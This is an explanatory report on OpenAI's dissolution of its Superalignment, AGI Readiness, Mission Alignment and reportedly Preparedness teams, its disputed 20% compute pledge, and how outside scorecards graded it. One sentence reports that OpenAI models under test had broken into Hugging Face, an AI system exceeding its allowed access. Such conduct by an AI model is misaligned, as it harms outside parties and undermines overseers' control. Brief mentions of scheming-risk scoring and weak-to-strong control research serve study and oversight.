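# How AI Lab Watch and other outside watchdogs judged OpenAI's safety team dissolutions

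## The teams OpenAI dissolved and the outsiders who judged it

OpenAI set up several teams from 2023 onwards to work on the dangers of advanced AI, and in 2024 it began to dissolve them. It closed its Superalignment team in May 2024, its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which the company denies. Each time, OpenAI gave the work to people elsewhere in the company, and it has mostly described the changes as routine or as a way of bringing safety closer to the people who build the models. Many outside critics took them as a sign that safety was losing priority to products.

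Two of the four teams were part of a reorganisation in late 2023. OpenAI had given up looking for a new head of trust and safety and replaced that division with three groups. According to The Verge's *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), Safety Systems worked on releasing models safely, Superalignment handled the problem of AI that surpasses human intelligence, and Preparedness assessed the safety of foundation models, the large general-purpose models underneath products such as ChatGPT.

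### Superalignment, May 2024

Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023 to solve that problem within four years for AI much smarter than humans, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by the time of the announcement. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the team.

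Both leaders resigned in the same week of May 2024. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, put Leike's resignation a couple of days after Sutskever's. OpenAI first named John Schulman, another co-founder, as the new lead for the work, which looked like a change of leadership. On 17 May, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into its broader research. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply with its research teams and had begun doing so "weeks ago".

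OpenAI dated the merger only to "weeks ago", which leaves unclear whether it began before or after the resignations. If it began before, OpenAI had a plan and was not just reacting to the two departures, but it was also breaking up the team while its leaders were still in their posts. If it began afterwards, "integration" was a euphemism for absorbing what remained of the team. Schulman's appointment doesn't settle the question, since alignment research can have a lead without having its own team.

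Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities for quite some time. He also complained that OpenAI put too little computing power into working out how to control AI much smarter than people. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed in a reply that there was a lot more to do. Greg Brockman, the company's president, followed with a longer post, signed "Sam and Greg", in which they said OpenAI was willing to delay releases over safety concerns.

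### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Miles Brundage's AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the rest of the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Brundage resigned in October 2024 after six years at the company and announced the end of the team in a farewell message to colleagues. Its economic researchers, until recently a sub-team, moved under Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist. OpenAI would assign everyone else to other teams and transfer some projects to a new Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam.

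Brundage left on better terms than Leike. In his message to colleagues, he wrote warmly about the company, which had offered to support his independent policy research. He left mostly because he wanted to publish without a company's limits, which he said had become too much. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He explained his resignation in the message but gave no reason why the team should end when he left.

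Mission Alignment, which inherited some of those projects, lasted about sixteen months. Altman announced Achiam as its head on 25 September 2024. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* broke the news that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam "chief futurist". OpenAI confirmed this to TechCrunch. In *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, Ropek (2026) reported that a spokesperson called such reorganisations routine in a fast-moving company. The spokesperson put the team at six or seven people and said they were doing similar work, but could not say where.

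The two outlets disagree about what the team was for. Platformer reported that it promoted OpenAI's stated mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity. Ropek called it the company's internal alignment unit and based the description of its task on OpenAI's alignment research blog and a job advertisement. Platformer's version is probably the right one. Three months after the closure, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, still listed an alignment team among the company's safety groups, as The Verge reported in *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*. In July 2026 OpenAI still had a head of alignment, Mia Glaese. The February closure therefore did not end alignment research at OpenAI, and it is a mistake to count it as a second Superalignment closure.

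It did make the older work harder to follow, because some of Brundage's projects had gone to Achiam's team, and after February nobody outside OpenAI could tell who had them. Achiam had left OpenAI by mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

### Preparedness, August 2026

Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set up the Preparedness team in 2023 to evaluate models for "catastrophic risks" before the public could use them. A December 2023 company policy formalized the team and created a Safety Advisory Group alongside it, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

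The Preparedness team's structure was never very settled. OpenAI moved Mądry to another research job in July 2024, and by the spring of 2025 a spokesperson was describing preparedness work as distributed across multiple teams. Yet in February 2026 the company hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness, and Kolter described it as a working team that May.

In a larger reshuffle in July 2026, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that all the safety teams would now report to Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Wired first reported the news, and TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* and ThePrint's *OpenAI safety chief Johannes Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle* (2026) repeated it. Chen said the reason for the change was that safety work should be part of developing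 the most advanced models and should shape decisions about models and launches earlier and more directly.

In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI models under test had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The work reportedly continued, with senior staff in existing teams taking charge of separate subjects such as biological and cyber risk. Scandinaro stayed at the company to study self-improving AI. According to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, Brockman said that more advanced technology needed "more robust" safeguards and that the restructuring would integrate research, safety, security and model development more deeply. The company also referred to a "streamlining process" ahead of its stock market listing.

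On 18 August OpenAI contradicted the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told several outlets, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologized for inaccurate information and said it understood that the only change was that Scandinaro no longer headed the team. TNW kept the original text of *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) under a correction, admitting that it should have asked OpenAI for comment and noting that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its story.

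Nobody disputes that separate senior people are now responsible for the biological and cyber work. The disagreement is only about whether they still make up the Preparedness team, as OpenAI maintains, or belong to other teams because that team no longer exists, as the newspaper reported. OpenAI's statement names no successor to Scandinaro, so the most junior named person overseeing all the subjects is Jain, who is also responsible for the rest of safety. That is a real change in structure, but the evidence only supports calling it a "reported dissolution".

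### Integration and deprioritization

OpenAI described the 2024 change as integration, which means moving a safety team's people and work into research or product teams. Deprioritization means giving safety work fewer resources, less authority or less attention, whether or not the organisation chart changes. A company can do either without the other. A researcher who moves from a closed safety team to work with the engineers training the next model may continue on the same problem with more chips and a better view of the model, or may spend most of the week on a product deadline. The organisation chart would look the same in both cases. A safety team's continued existence is also weak evidence that its work is a priority, since Leike's complaint about computing power concerned a period when Superalignment was a named team with two senior leaders.

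There is a serious case for integrating safety staff into other teams. TNW, setting out the reading more favourable to OpenAI, argued that a central risk team can become a place where colleagues file warnings and forget them. Its members may also work too far from the models to understand them. Google and Meta had also dispersed their safety and responsibility teams by 2024, and they too argued against confining the work to a separate group. The critics Axios summarised that year thought a dedicated team was the best way to secure resources and a role in leaders' decisions. In July 2026 critics added that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product than one that reports separately. The two sides disagree about what safety staff can see and stop under each structure, and outsiders need other kinds of evidence to settle that.

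Compute, the computing power (mainly specialised chips) that companies use to train and run AI systems, is the most direct measure of a company's priorities, because it is scarce and every team wants it. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to research on aligning superintelligence, which gave outsiders a figure to check. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the compute needed for monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, meaning the compute used to run models rather than train them. That is a substantial amount, but it has no bearing on whether OpenAI kept its pledge, because it is extra compute for monitoring certain models as they run rather than for alignment research.

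Staff numbers are easier to find, but they are hard to compare. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained that August. The May 2026 figure of about 200 includes people who write guardrails, set model policy and run investigations, so it can't show that OpenAI replaced the people it had lost. Kolter said that other teams were doing some of the research that had belonged to Superalignment and AGI Readiness, but not how much.

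The Preparedness team had no veto over releases under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. TNW therefore overstated what the team could lose in July when it wrote that a named team "owned that call" under the old structure. Preparedness work also continued after the reported dissolution. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its coming model Astra might have reached the framework's Critical level for cyber capability, which requires safeguards during development and not only at release. Over the same weeks, it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run. Someone at OpenAI could still slow development, but the company did not name who decided, so it is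 unclear whether safety staff or research managers had the decisive say.

The remaining evidence is published research. Outsiders can check whether people from a dissolved team keep publishing on the same problems, and how often. But Brundage's complaint about limits on publication is a reason not to read too much into a small number of papers, because a company that keeps its work private looks much like one that has stopped doing it.

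### The outside judges

The people who judged OpenAI had only public information about this to work from. Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch, a website that scored AI companies on their safety practices and collected evidence of what they had promised and done. He stopped maintaining it in September 2025, so it covers neither of the 2026 cases. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates how well AI companies manage risk. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of outside experts grades the companies.

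Much of the argument took place on two discussion sites with overlapping readers. LessWrong grew up around the study of reasoning and has long attracted people worried about advanced AI. The EA Forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Some of its readers doubted OpenAI's safety teams from the start. When leopold's post *OpenAI's new Preparedness team is hiring* urged them to apply, one commenter asked whether senior management would actually stop AGI research if the team concluded that stopping was the best way to reduce the risk. If not, the commenter wrote, the team could be another case of corporate "safety-washing", safety work that a company announces mainly to look responsible.

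## Zach Stein-Perlman on OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety

Outsiders can judge a company by checking whether it kept a public promise, but only if the promise is precise enough to break and they can see some of what the company did next. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of compute for superintelligence alignment looked like a good candidate for this check because it specified a percentage and a period of years. Zach Stein-Perlman returned to the pledge several times between April and August 2024, and publicly corrected himself about part of it.

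### AI Lab Watch

Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch on 30 April 2024. The site scored the leading AI companies against his list of things they should do to make their work safer. Michael Keenan did most of the web development, but Stein-Perlman did the rest alone, with no funding and no organisation. He had originally wanted the site to attract public attention. Some weeks before the launch he decided that it wouldn't, and he published it largely to learn from readers whether to carry on. He told them that a version built for publicity would need a credible organisation behind it and recognised experts to do the scoring. He expected someone else to make one soon.

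Apart from the scores, he kept a page of companies' commitments. He argued that when companies decide on a good safety measure, they should announce it and show that they are carrying it out, partly because this makes them more likely to follow through. He also wanted companies to distinguish binding commitments from explanations of their plans.

Another page collected what he called "integrity incidents", cases where a company had apparently lied, broken a promise or behaved in a shady way. He announced it in a short post, *New page*, and explained in the comments that he had dropped a planned overall comparison of the companies because he had little confidence in his own high-level judgments on the subject. When a reader remarked on how short the Google DeepMind section was, he advised inferring only a little from that. He lived in the San Francisco Bay Area and heard more about some companies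 than others. OpenAI and Anthropic also talked more and promised more in public, so they had more opportunities to be caught out. He knew of no incidents at Elon Musk's company xAI, which never talked about safety, but he warned readers not to conclude that xAI was trustworthy.

That warning also applies to the 20% pledge. Critics could hold OpenAI to a figure only because it had published one, and they could not have accused a company that promised nothing of breaking a pledge.

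Stein-Perlman also tracked OpenAI's exit agreements, in which the company threatened to take departing employees' equity unless they signed a promise never to criticise it. Altman said in May 2024 that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Stein-Perlman replied that the question was whether the company had threatened to, and he suspected Altman of saying something "technically true". He later made a very similar complaint about OpenAI's promise of computing power.

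### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI stated the pledge twice, in slightly different words, in its announcement *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023). In the opening lines, it said it was starting a new team and dedicating 20% of the compute it had secured to date "to this effort". Further down, it said it would dedicate the same 20% over four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment. It called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute.

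The 20% was a share of a fixed amount of computing power. Three weeks later, Leike told Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, that "secured to date" meant everything OpenAI had access to in July 2023 plus everything it had already ordered (Filan, 2023, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*). It excluded anything the company ordered afterwards. When Filan asked whether OpenAI would keep to the same proportion as it acquired more, Leike said it depended how things went. He said the researchers might need much less than the 20% or a lot more, and he was optimistic that they could get more if they had a good way to use it.

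The period was four years, ending in July 2027, and OpenAI published no schedule for it.

The two versions differ on who was to use the compute. On their own, the opening lines imply that it was for the new team, but the longer passage ties it to a research problem. Leike took the latter view when he spoke to Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He said the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". For example, his researchers might develop a method, and a team better at running things on a large scale might then use much of the allocation to run it.

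The new team's problem was narrower than safety in general. OpenAI wrote that the team's work would add to its existing work on making current models like ChatGPT safer and on risks such as misuse, bias and disinformation. Leike made the same distinction when he spoke with Wiblin. He described fixing jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and monitoring abuse as part of the work on ChatGPT, while his own project was about alignment problems that "we don't really have yet".

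Compute mattered more to this team than to most research groups of its size because the team planned to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher and then run it on a very large scale. Leike described this to Filan as turning compute into alignment. He had about 20 people in July 2023 and thought it unlikely that the team would grow past a hundred within the four years. He said the 20% figure was meant to be large enough to show that OpenAI was serious, but small enough that the company could still train leading models. He thought this compute might exceed all other investment in alignment combined.

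### How little the pledge could mean

A fixed amount of compute becomes a smaller share of the total as the total grows. The figures below are only illustrative and assume that OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023 and that its total tripled every year. The third column shows the pledged 20 units as a share of the total at each date. The last column shows the same for 5 units, the amount OpenAI would owe each year if it spread the 20 evenly over the four years.

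| July | Total compute | 20 units as a share | 5 units as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2024 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 2025 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 2026 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 2027 | 8,100 | 0.25% | 0.06% |

The last column is there because the team did not know which of the two OpenAI meant. In the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous...* (Kahn, 2024), a person familiar with the team's work said that nobody had ever set out how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with most of the compute in the fourth.

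If a unit stands for a fixed amount of computing capacity used for a year, the first reading commits OpenAI to 80 units over the whole period, and the other two commit it to 20 each. The longer a company waits, the smaller the share of its capacity it needs to deliver either total. In the illustration, a company that had given nothing for three years could deliver all 80 units in the final year with about 3% of the capacity it owned at the start of that year.

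In the discussion under Stein-Perlman's launch announcement, a commenter objected that AI Lab Watch gave OpenAI no credit for a "hard commitment" of 20% of its compute, or roughly 20% of its budget, to the Superalignment team. Stein-Perlman agreed that such commitments deserved notice but denied that this one was "huge". He said it covered only compute secured by July 2023, which might be quite little by 2027 because compute use was growing exponentially. He allowed that the commenter might have private information, but said that, based on public information, OpenAI could keep its word without doing much. He added that even 5% of a company's whole compute would be nice.

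According to the commenter, OpenAI employees outside the Superalignment team had complained that it had too much compute while they had too little, and people on the team talked about their compute as a real strategic asset.

### What the team received

Two weeks later the team's leaders resigned. Stein-Perlman started a running log of the news, *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*. He first wrote that the "[r]easons are unclear (as usual when safety people leave OpenAI)." On 17 May he added Leike's statement and a TechCrunch report that OpenAI had often denied the team's requests for compute. When Altman and Brockman published their reply the next day, he wrote that it "doesn't really say anything".

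Kahn's report followed on 21 May and is the most detailed public account of what happened to the compute. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" capacity between budget meetings. The sources said senior managers routinely rejected the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

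The team did publish some research, including a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. But one source told Kahn that the lack of compute had held up the team's more ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members voted to dismiss Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever did not come back to work after that, and the team lost the one person with enough standing to argue for its share of computing power. Another said the problems had been there from the beginning.

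The commenter's story about jealous colleagues could still be true. A team of 25 people can get far less than a fifth of the company's compute and still have more per person than other teams. The complaints may also date from before November 2023, when by most accounts access was better. But they are hearsay, while Kahn's sources were describing the allocation of a team whose work they knew. Those sources spoke anonymously, some for fear of losing their jobs or equity, so nobody outside Fortune can tell how many had worked on the team or had reasons to resent its closure, but Leike said much the same under his own name.

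In April 2026, The New Yorker reported that the team had received only around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware, according to a summary by the newsletter Tech Brew. If that is a share of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, it is far below an even spread of 5% a year, though it matches the opening years of the slowest schedule that Kahn's source described. If it is a share of everything OpenAI had by the spring of 2024, it could be close to the even spread, since 5 units are 1.7% of the total in the second row of the table. Either way, the team got much less than the announcement had led readers to expect. But the figure cannot prove that OpenAI broke the literal terms of its promise, which runs until July 2027.

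### The letter to the senators

On 22 July 2024, five United States senators wrote to Altman with twelve questions about safety and employment practices. They opened the letter, published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024), by asking whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources" to AI safety research. If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was giving to such research.

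They had overstated OpenAI's promise, since 20% of all its computing resources would be far more than 20% of what it had secured by July 2023. They had also asked OpenAI for the actual percentage only if it answered no.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company continued to uphold its commitment of at least 20% of the computing resources it "had secured" to AI safety "over a multi-year period". He added that the commitment had always applied to safety efforts across the company, "not just to a specific team". As NDTV reported, Altman repeated the point on X the next day and promised at least 20% of "the computing resources" to safety work across the company. He cited the promise of the previous July but left out that it covered only the compute secured by then.

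Stein-Perlman read the letter as a denial that OpenAI had ever committed compute to Superalignment, and angrily called it "straightforward gaslighting". He admitted he had found no fully explicit statement that the compute was for the team. But he thought the announcement was pretty clear, and as far as he knew, everyone had understood it that way, including people at OpenAI.

He then reread the longer passage in the announcement and published a clarification. He wrote that OpenAI had committed the compute to superintelligence alignment, not to the Superalignment team. He still thought OpenAI had violated the spirit of that commitment by refusing to give the team compute, or even a plan for when it would get some, although the literal wording might not require OpenAI to provide any compute until 2027.

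The correction was right but could have gone a little further. Stein-Perlman had written that he never heard anyone suggest the compute was for more than Superalignment, but Leike had told Wiblin almost exactly that in a public interview a year earlier. Kwon therefore had a good case about which team the compute was for, but his letter was misleading about the kind of work. In 2023 OpenAI had promised compute for aligning AI much smarter than humans. In 2024 it described the same promise as compute for "AI safety", which could include filters for ChatGPT and tests of the next model. The compute for monitoring models that OpenAI described in August 2026 would count only towards the later version of the promise.

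Stein-Perlman also faulted OpenAI for the confusion over the 20% figure. He wrote that most people took the pledge to mean 20% of OpenAI's compute, and that a company that makes a confusing announcement and then fails to clear it up is partly to blame for the confusion. The senators made this mistake, as did NDTV in its report of OpenAI's reply to them. Tech Brew was still describing the pledge in 2026 as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power for the team. OpenAI had not hidden the correct definition, which Leike gave on two podcasts in the summer of 2023. But when five senators asked OpenAI a direct question based on the wrong definition, the company did not correct them.

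### What the compute says about the dissolution

Closing the Superalignment team did not necessarily break OpenAI's pledge. The fuller wording and Leike's explanation indicate that OpenAI promised the compute to a research problem, in which case it could close the team and still spend the 20% on that problem elsewhere by July 2027. If it had promised the compute to the team itself, dissolving the team after ten months made the promise impossible to keep, whatever the deadline.

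The refusals support Leike's complaint that the team was short of compute, but they all came before the closure, so they don't show what happened to the work afterwards. Kahn's sources knew how much compute one team had received, but no comparable account exists of how much other teams used on the same problem, before or after May 2024. The closure also made the pledge harder to check, because there was no longer a single compute budget that someone could leak.

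Kahn read Altman and Brockman's reply to Leike as a sign that OpenAI was moving towards testing the models it was currently developing and away from theoretical work on controlling more powerful ones later. If OpenAI followed that course, compute for safety as a whole could have grown while the share for superintelligence alignment shrank. The New Yorker's reporting, as Tech Brew summarised it, fits this. Altman told the magazine that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". When its reporters asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing."

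A separate team was not necessarily the better arrangement. Several AI safety experts told The Information in 2024 that separating Superalignment from the rest of OpenAI's research might have been a problem all along. By Kahn's account, the team's access to computing power depended heavily on one well-connected leader and got worse once that leader was gone, which gives the experts some support. The same article said critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority, because it appeared to put more power directly under Altman.

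## What the safety scorecards measured and how OpenAI's scores moved

A scorecard rates companies on a list of safety practices and combines the ratings into one score or grade. Zach Stein-Perlman, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute have each scored OpenAI more than once. If OpenAI's score fell after it closed a team, that would be some evidence that it was giving safety less priority, and unlike the compute figures, this evidence would not depend on leaks. But the comparison requires a rating from before the closure, and the team's work must carry enough weight in the scorecard to change the total.

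Most of the scorecards can't be used to compare OpenAI's scores before and after a team closed, because of when they were published. SaferAI first rated the companies in October 2024 and the institute first graded them that December, months after Superalignment ended. AI Lab Watch launched 17 days before news of that closure, but Stein-Perlman had stopped maintaining it by the time OpenAI closed Mission Alignment. Only SaferAI and the institute rated OpenAI both before and after the Mission Alignment closure. SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026. The institute's latest edition uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, about two months before the reported end of Preparedness.

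### The first AI Lab Watch scorecard

Stein-Perlman's 2024 scorecard had a category called "alignment program". After OpenAI closed Superalignment, a commenter on LessWrong asked whether the company's score there should drop to 0. Nobody in the thread answered. Zero would have been too harsh, because Stein-Perlman's notes on the category discussed how much alignment research each company published, and a fall in publications would have taken months to show. OpenAI had also said the research would continue under Schulman.

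The category disappeared in 2025, when Stein-Perlman replaced the whole scorecard. In the comments on *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), a commenter called Linch had noted that the site rated OpenAI and Anthropic as the "least-bad options". On the 2025 version, OpenAI came third, behind Google DeepMind. The two rankings don't measure the same thing, because Stein-Perlman had rewritten the criteria from scratch, so the change in OpenAI's position can't by itself be attributed to the loss of Superalignment.

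Dan H, the commenter who had wanted OpenAI to get credit for its 20% pledge, also wrote a long critique of the 2024 criteria. One complaint was about scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Stein-Perlman gave a company twice as many points for having someone work on it as for red teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Dan H thought outsiders could assess red teaming, but called the scalable oversight criterion "an EA vibes check". He also objected that a company could earn the points without using the research on the models it released, and that the same work seemed to count in three categories. Stein-Perlman thanked him for the feedback but disagreed with some of the facts.

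Because of the triple counting, OpenAI would have lost points in three places on the 2024 scorecard if it had ended alignment research completely. But if one person working on scalable oversight was enough to earn the points, OpenAI could have gone from 25 researchers to one without losing points.

Another commenter suggested scoring transparency and proposed that companies regularly report the compute and other resources each safety team received. Those figures would have tested Leike's complaint directly, but OpenAI did not publish them. Stein-Perlman had the same difficulty scoring security. He agreed with Dan H that Google probably protected its assets better than OpenAI or Anthropic, but said it was hard to capture this "with objective criteria based on public information".

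He also kept his page of company commitments separate from the scorecard, so neither OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute nor its failure to give the Superalignment team that compute affected its score.

### How OpenAI got 17% in 2025

The rebuilt scorecard had seven categories. Stein-Perlman scored each company from 0 to 100% in every category and weighted the categories by how important he thought they were and how much the available evidence could reveal. The table shows OpenAI's AI Lab Watch scores as of 13 July 2025. The last column is the weight multiplied by the score.

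| Category | Weight | OpenAI's score | Points in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 32% | 8.6 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 2% | 0.4 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 37% | 5.2 |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 5% | 0.6 |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 0% | 0 |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 32% | 2.6 |
| Planning | 6% | 0% | 0 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **17.4** |

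The site showed this as 17%, against 27% for Anthropic, 21% for Google DeepMind and 5% for Meta.

Dissolving an alignment team would affect the third row most directly. Stein-Perlman used it to score whether a company did research on extreme risks, published it, and helped outside researchers with mentoring and deep access to its models. If he had decided OpenAI had stopped all of this, its score would have fallen 5.2 points to about 12%, which was still third and more than twice Meta's score. None of the four dissolutions came close to ending all safety research at OpenAI, so a realistic deduction would have been much smaller.

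The end of Superalignment may also have contributed to OpenAI's zero for planning. Stein-Perlman wanted companies to plan for dangerous capabilities arriving soon and for safety turning out to be hard. In 2023 OpenAI had at least the outline of such a plan in the team's proposal to build an automated alignment researcher. Arb Research reviewed the company's safety work in 2025 and listed several safety teams but "No named successor to Superalignment". It also found no public alignment agenda. However, a perfect score for planning would have added only six points.

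Preparedness mattered more to this scorecard than Superalignment did. The Preparedness team tested models for dangerous capabilities, which came under risk assessment, the category that supplied half of OpenAI's total. If the team's reported dissolution in 2026 had made those tests worse, OpenAI's score might have changed in an up-to-date version of AI Lab Watch. The dissolution alone would not have changed it, because Stein-Perlman was scoring the tests and what OpenAI disclosed about them.

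Small changes in the total are hard to interpret. By the time Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, OpenAI's score had risen to 34% for risk assessment, 3% for scheming and 9% for misuse, and fallen to 35% for safety research. With the July weights, these changes add about one point to the total. OpenAI dissolved none of the four teams between July and September. A closure would have had to lower the safety research score by seven percentage points to take one point off the total, and readers could not have distinguished a one-point drop from ordinary revision.

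When Stein-Perlman announced the new version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025), he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the site as a collection of information. When a reader asked why, in that case, it had so many numbers, he replied that they conveyed a lot of real information and were much better than any substitute then available. Another commenter liked the breakdown but thought it silly to give percentages "based on guesswork", and asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean.

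OpenAI's 37% for safety research is the share of the available credit that Stein-Perlman gave it, not the share it completed of the research it should have done. He described his criteria and weights on the homepage as "largely judgment calls". The scores are still useful for comparing companies at one date, since he applied the same criteria to all of them. His written notes on what each company had done are better evidence than the percentages for judging the closures of OpenAI's safety teams, and he said that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers".

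### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) came out seven months after AI Lab Watch launched. It was the kind of expert-graded scorecard that Stein-Perlman had expected someone else to make.

The institute's staff collect evidence about each company and sort it by indicator, a specific practice such as testing by outsiders before release. A panel of independent reviewers uses this evidence to give each company a letter grade in each domain, or group of indicators, that they know about. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the domains. It uses the American scale, on which an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0.

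Seven reviewers judged nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The reviewers included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and David Krueger, a machine learning researcher at the University of Montreal. The institute also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which OpenAI and four others answered. Nine questions covered safety practices, frameworks and teams, and the rest covered whistleblowing, external testing, and the use of new models inside the company. Companies can use the survey to tell the reviewers about work that their public documents leave out, but the institute says it cannot verify the companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

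| Edition | OpenAI's overall grade | Score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | D+ | 1.32 | D- |
| Summer 2025 | C | 2.10 | F |
| Winter 2025 | C+ | 2.31 | D |
| Summer 2026 | C | 2.28 | D+ |

The existential safety domain is closest to Superalignment's work. It covers a company's strategy for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, its monitoring of models in internal use, its published safety research and its support for outside researchers.

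Between the first two editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, OpenAI's overall score rose by 0.78 while its existential safety grade fell to an F. Reviewers for the index (2025) credited the company with publishing its whistleblowing policy, which helps employees raise concerns but is weak evidence of how much alignment research they are doing. Both editions came out after the 2024 team closures, so neither can show how OpenAI would have scored with the Superalignment team in place, though the fall to an F is consistent with the view that long-term safety had suffered since then.

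Most of OpenAI's improvement since 2024 has come from what it publishes. Its grade for transparency and communication was D- in the first edition, and its 2026 grade in the corresponding domain, information sharing, was B-. Its grade for safety frameworks, the documents in which companies set out how they will handle severe risks, rose from D- to C+. When the letter grades are converted back into numbers, these two domains account for about three-fifths of the rise in the overall score, and existential safety for about a tenth. A company can raise its score this way while moving researchers off long-term problems.

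OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, between the last two editions. Its overall score fell by 0.03 between those editions, while its existential safety grade rose. A drop from C+ to C in just one of the six domains would have lowered the overall score by more, 0.05. The change in OpenAI's overall grade from C+ to C therefore makes the decline look larger than it was. A C+ is worth 2.3, and the institute appears to give each company the highest letter whose value its score reaches, so OpenAI's grade changed when its score went from just above 2.3 to just below it. The 2026 report gives the grade as C in its tables but C+ in its text.

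There were other reasons for a small drop. The institute added two indicators, serious incidents and military use, to its domain on current harms. Reviewers brought up the case of Adam Raine, whose family is suing OpenAI over alleged self-harm and wrongful death. The panel also gained a member, Robert Trager of Oxford University. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator within a domain, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much of a change in score came from OpenAI's conduct and how much from the judging.

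The grade for OpenAI's long-term safety work has a limited effect on its overall score. If the panel had given it zero for existential safety in 2026 instead of a D+, its overall score would have fallen from 2.28 to about 2.06, still a C. OpenAI's competitors also do badly in this domain. No company got more than a D for it in the December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Fortune (2025) that reviewers found the companies' lack of a plan for controlling superintelligence "kind of jarring".

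The 2026 reviewers judged that even the three leading companies had "no explicit safety strategy". They still ranked these companies above the rest for their research track record and their support for outside researchers. A track record builds up over years, so papers the Superalignment team wrote before May 2024 may still be helping OpenAI's grade.

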